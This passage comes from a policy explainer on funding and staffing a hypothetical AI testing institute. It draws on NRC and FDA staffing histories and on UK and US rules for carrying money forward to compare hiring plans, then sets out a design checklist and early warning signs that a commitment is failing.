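The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went through a similar surge. After Congress passed tax incentives for nuclear power in 2005, the commission hired heavily for an expected increase in work that never came. By 2017 it had 587 fewer full-time posts than at its 2011 peak, according to *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

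It was reasonable for the commission to shrink, because it had less work than expected. But its savings programme also removed many of the coordinators who monitored whether new staff were completing their training, according to the *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025) by its internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

Then demand picked up. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the commission was struggling to hire and keep the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. In the 2023 financial year, it aimed to recruit 400 people but hired 281, and 199 left. It ended the year with 2,722 staff and a budget for about 2,880, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024). The earlier cuts were probably not the only cause of the shortfall, since a reviving industry would have been looking for the same engineers.

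### What the model leaves out

The commission's experience suggests changes to the example. About 7.5 percent of its staff left in 2023, whereas nobody leaves the invented institute by choice. One type of nuclear inspector can take more than two years to qualify. The table shows how these and two other changes affect the six-year totals when there is no cut.

| Assumption | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
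|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,100 | 2,250 | 2,300 |
| Recruits are half as useful in their first year | 2,250 | 2,325 | 2,350 |
| Each recruit takes a quarter of a colleague's time for a year | 2,025 | 2,213 | 2,275 |
| 7.5 percent leave each year and the institute replaces them | 1,965 | 2,104 | 2,128 |
| Recruits become useful only in their third year | 1,800 | 2,100 | 2,200 |

The order stays the same, but in the last row the surge has no benefit. Plan A would dismiss its recruits just as they became useful, so the extra £120 million would add no experienced staff-years to the 1,800 that the base budget provides. A planner who expects danger within two years should first check that recruits can learn the work within one year.

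The model also assumes that the institute can hire everyone it plans to. If it recruited only as successfully as the nuclear commission did, Plan A would get about 210 of its 300 recruits in year 1. Rising pay weakens the steady plan because its reserve buys less each year. If pay rises by 3 percent a year and the reserve earns no interest, Plan C's lead over Plan B falls from 50 staff-years to a little over 30.

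A bigger gap in the model is that experienced staff-years are not the same as protection. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (The FDA Group, 2026), a consultancy's summary of an Endpoints News analysis, reports that the FDA still met nearly all its deadlines for the new drugs it approved in 2025, despite its job losses that year. A body may be able to lose a fifth of its staff for a year without much visible effect. If so, the model exaggerates the harm from a cut.

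But that analysis covered only the 53 novel drugs approved, so it left out any applications that were still delayed. A separate analysis, which included new uses for existing drugs, found that the agency completed 78 percent of approvals on time in the second half of the year, down from the usual 85 to 90 percent. Drug reviewers also work to fixed deadlines on applications that companies submit. An AI testing institute has to look for dangers nobody has reported, and there would be no missed deadline to show that it was looking less carefully.

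Finally, the model treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it is done. Better AI tools could make a tester in year 6 worth several in year 1, which favours saving. Early research that changes how developers build their next AI systems would favour the surge.

### Rules against saving

Many public bodies could not follow Plan C because they are not allowed to carry that much money forward. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* for 2025–26 lets a department move a small part of an underspend into the next year. For day-to-day spending, the limit is 2 percent of the budget in small departments and 0.75 percent in the largest. The department decides whether the separate public bodies it funds can do the same.

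Suppose the institute belongs to a department with a day-to-day budget of £10 billion and a limit of 1 percent. The department could carry forward £100 million at the end of year 1, just enough for Plan C if no other programme needed any of the allowance. But to stop spending power from building up, the Treasury reduces the amount a department may carry into the next year by the amount it brought in from the previous one. At the end of year 2, the institute would have £80 million left, and it would lose all of it because the rule would subtract £100 million.

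| Rule on unspent money | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute may carry it forward freely | 2,100 | 2,250 | 2,300 |
| British rule, with the department's full allowance | 2,100 | 1,950 | 1,900 |

The ranking of the plans would reverse if the institute could not carry any money forward, because it would then have to spend all £180 million in year 1. It could hire 600 extra people, but would have to dismiss them before they became useful.

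Large capital programmes have more freedom and may spread up to 20 percent of a year's budget over several later years. Even if the institute qualified, it could spread only £36 million of its £180 million annual budget this way.

American agencies face a similar problem. Most must commit their annual budgets by the end of the financial year or return the unspent money. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal purchases and found that 8.7 percent of agencies' spending occurred in the last week of the year, nearly five times the average for other weeks. Computer projects that began in that week were much more likely to get poor quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry over money for such projects, showed no drop in quality, though that comparison is based on one agency and few contracts.

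Letting agencies save helps only if legislators don't punish them for it. An agency gains nothing if Congress cuts its next budget by the amount it saved, so Chicago Booth's summary of the research suggests that Congress should promise not to make such cuts or take the savings. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that even a 50 percent chance of Congress keeping this promise would bring almost three-quarters of the benefit.

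The simplest solution in Britain is to ask for the money in yearly instalments. An extra £20 million in each of six years would pay for Plan C without the institute having to carry money forward, but it would leave the institute with no reserve. If the government then halved the whole £80 million budget in years 3 and 4, the institute would get 1,700 experienced staff-years, compared with 2,000 with a reserve. A sensible mixture is to take yearly instalments for salaries and spend some of the money in year 1 on equipment that will last.

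### A design checklist

1. **Set the core.** Use the sorting rule to decide which activities belong in it, then work out how many people they need. If ministers would want 450 experienced testers in an emergency, the institute can grow by half in a year and it expects a year's warning, the core is 300. Keeping 300 people through two years of half budgets takes a £60 million reserve. At the start of year 3, Plan C has £80 million, Plan B exactly £60 million and Plan A nothing.

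2. **Choose the growth rate.** Plan A doubles the staff in a year, Plan B adds half and Plan C a third. Take the fastest rate at which the institute can recruit and teach people well, then lower it if the base budget could not support them afterwards. A faster rate makes sense if the danger may come soon and recruits learn quickly. The plan should look past the next budget, as GAO advised the nuclear commission to do. The commission now forecasts its workload over five years.

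3. **Attach one money device and one legal device that fail for different reasons.** Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of failing over six years. If the failures are independent, both fail in 9 percent of cases. If the same election would end both, the figure is 30 percent, and the planner has really bought only one device.

| Money device | Legal device | Could one event end both? |
|---|---|---|
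| Multi-year settlement | Mission set by ministers | Yes, a new minister can change both |
| Fees on developers | Approval needed before release | Partly, since developers may lobby against both |
| Reserve held by outside trustees | Duty in statute to test and publish | Less easily; ministers control neither alone |

4. **Write the conditions for cutting.** They should state what evidence would justify a cut, who judges it and how quickly the cut happens. For the invented institute, the rule might be to shrink towards 150 people over two years if independent reviewers find, two years running, that developers changed nothing because of its tests. Another might close a testing method within months if models can easily evade it, and move its staff to other work. The institute should not appoint the reviewers.

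The conditions should also specify who leaves. A government in a hurry tends to dismiss the people it can remove most easily. A lawyer told Regulatory Focus (2025) that most or all of the staff laid off from the FDA's medical device centre in February 2025 had joined within the past one or two years. If Plan A's recruits were dismissed that way after their first year, the institute would have wasted the £60 million it spent training them.

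### Early signs that a commitment is failing

Each of the signs below can have an innocent cause, so the response should be cheap enough to use on a false alarm.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership vacant for more than three months | A careful search, or a slow confirmation | A named deputy takes over with full powers, and the minister reports monthly on the search |
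| Results unpublished for more than two months after a test | A security flaw that the developer is still fixing | Publish a summary by default; an outside reviewer must approve any longer delay |
| Spending more than 5 percent below plan | Late deliveries, or a shortage of good applicants | Publish recruits and leavers against targets each quarter, and correct pay or hiring rules |
| A legal deadline moves | Technical standards are not ready | Require a vote, a new date and temporary rules for the most dangerous models |
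| The mission changes | The danger itself has changed | Publish which tests will stop, and give Parliament time to object |

If each sign appeared by chance in one year out of five at a healthy institute, two or more would appear together in about a quarter of years, but three or more in only 6 percent. This assumes the signs are independent, which they are not entirely, because an institute without a director may also publish late. Even so, three at once should prompt an outside review within weeks. The US centre showed at least three in 2026. ABC News reported vacant leadership and unpublished results, and the centre's mission had also changed.

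A temporary leader can keep tests running, but may be reluctant to publish a finding that annoys the people who will choose the permanent leader. The deputy therefore needs a fixed term that ministers can't cut short. For the same reason, it is safer for the institute to publish results unless someone objects than to wait for a director's approval. The institute can also send its full findings to a trusted foreign institute, so that no single government can suppress them.

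Underspending needs early attention, particularly in Britain, where a department can carry forward only the unspent money it has forecast by about the end of November. An institute that learns in February that it has missed its recruitment targets is too late to carry forward the money left over. A simple way to monitor this is to compare the number of people hired with the goals every three months, as the FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* do.

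The FDA also agreed to an outside assessment of its recruitment. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025) found that the agency was generally able to attract and keep qualified people. The assessment appeared in July, but its data ended on 31 January 2025, about two weeks before the layoffs began. An occasional assessment can explain why recruitment is slow, but noticing a sudden loss of staff in time requires quarterly figures.

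A postponed deadline is hardest to judge when the reason is good. The test is whether anyone has started fixing the cause of the delay. If the deadline moved because standards are missing, the government should name the people writing them and publish their progress. A second delay for the same reason suggests that nobody with enough authority wants the rule to take effect.

An institute's mission can change too gradually to be noticed. The institute may keep its name and budget while moving staff, a few at a time, from testing for dangerous abilities to testing whether products meet standards. A yearly table of staff hours by type of test would reveal this. If the hours spent testing for dangerous abilities fall by more than a quarter without a published reason, a donor or legislator who funded that work should either ask the institute to move the money back or stop funding it.
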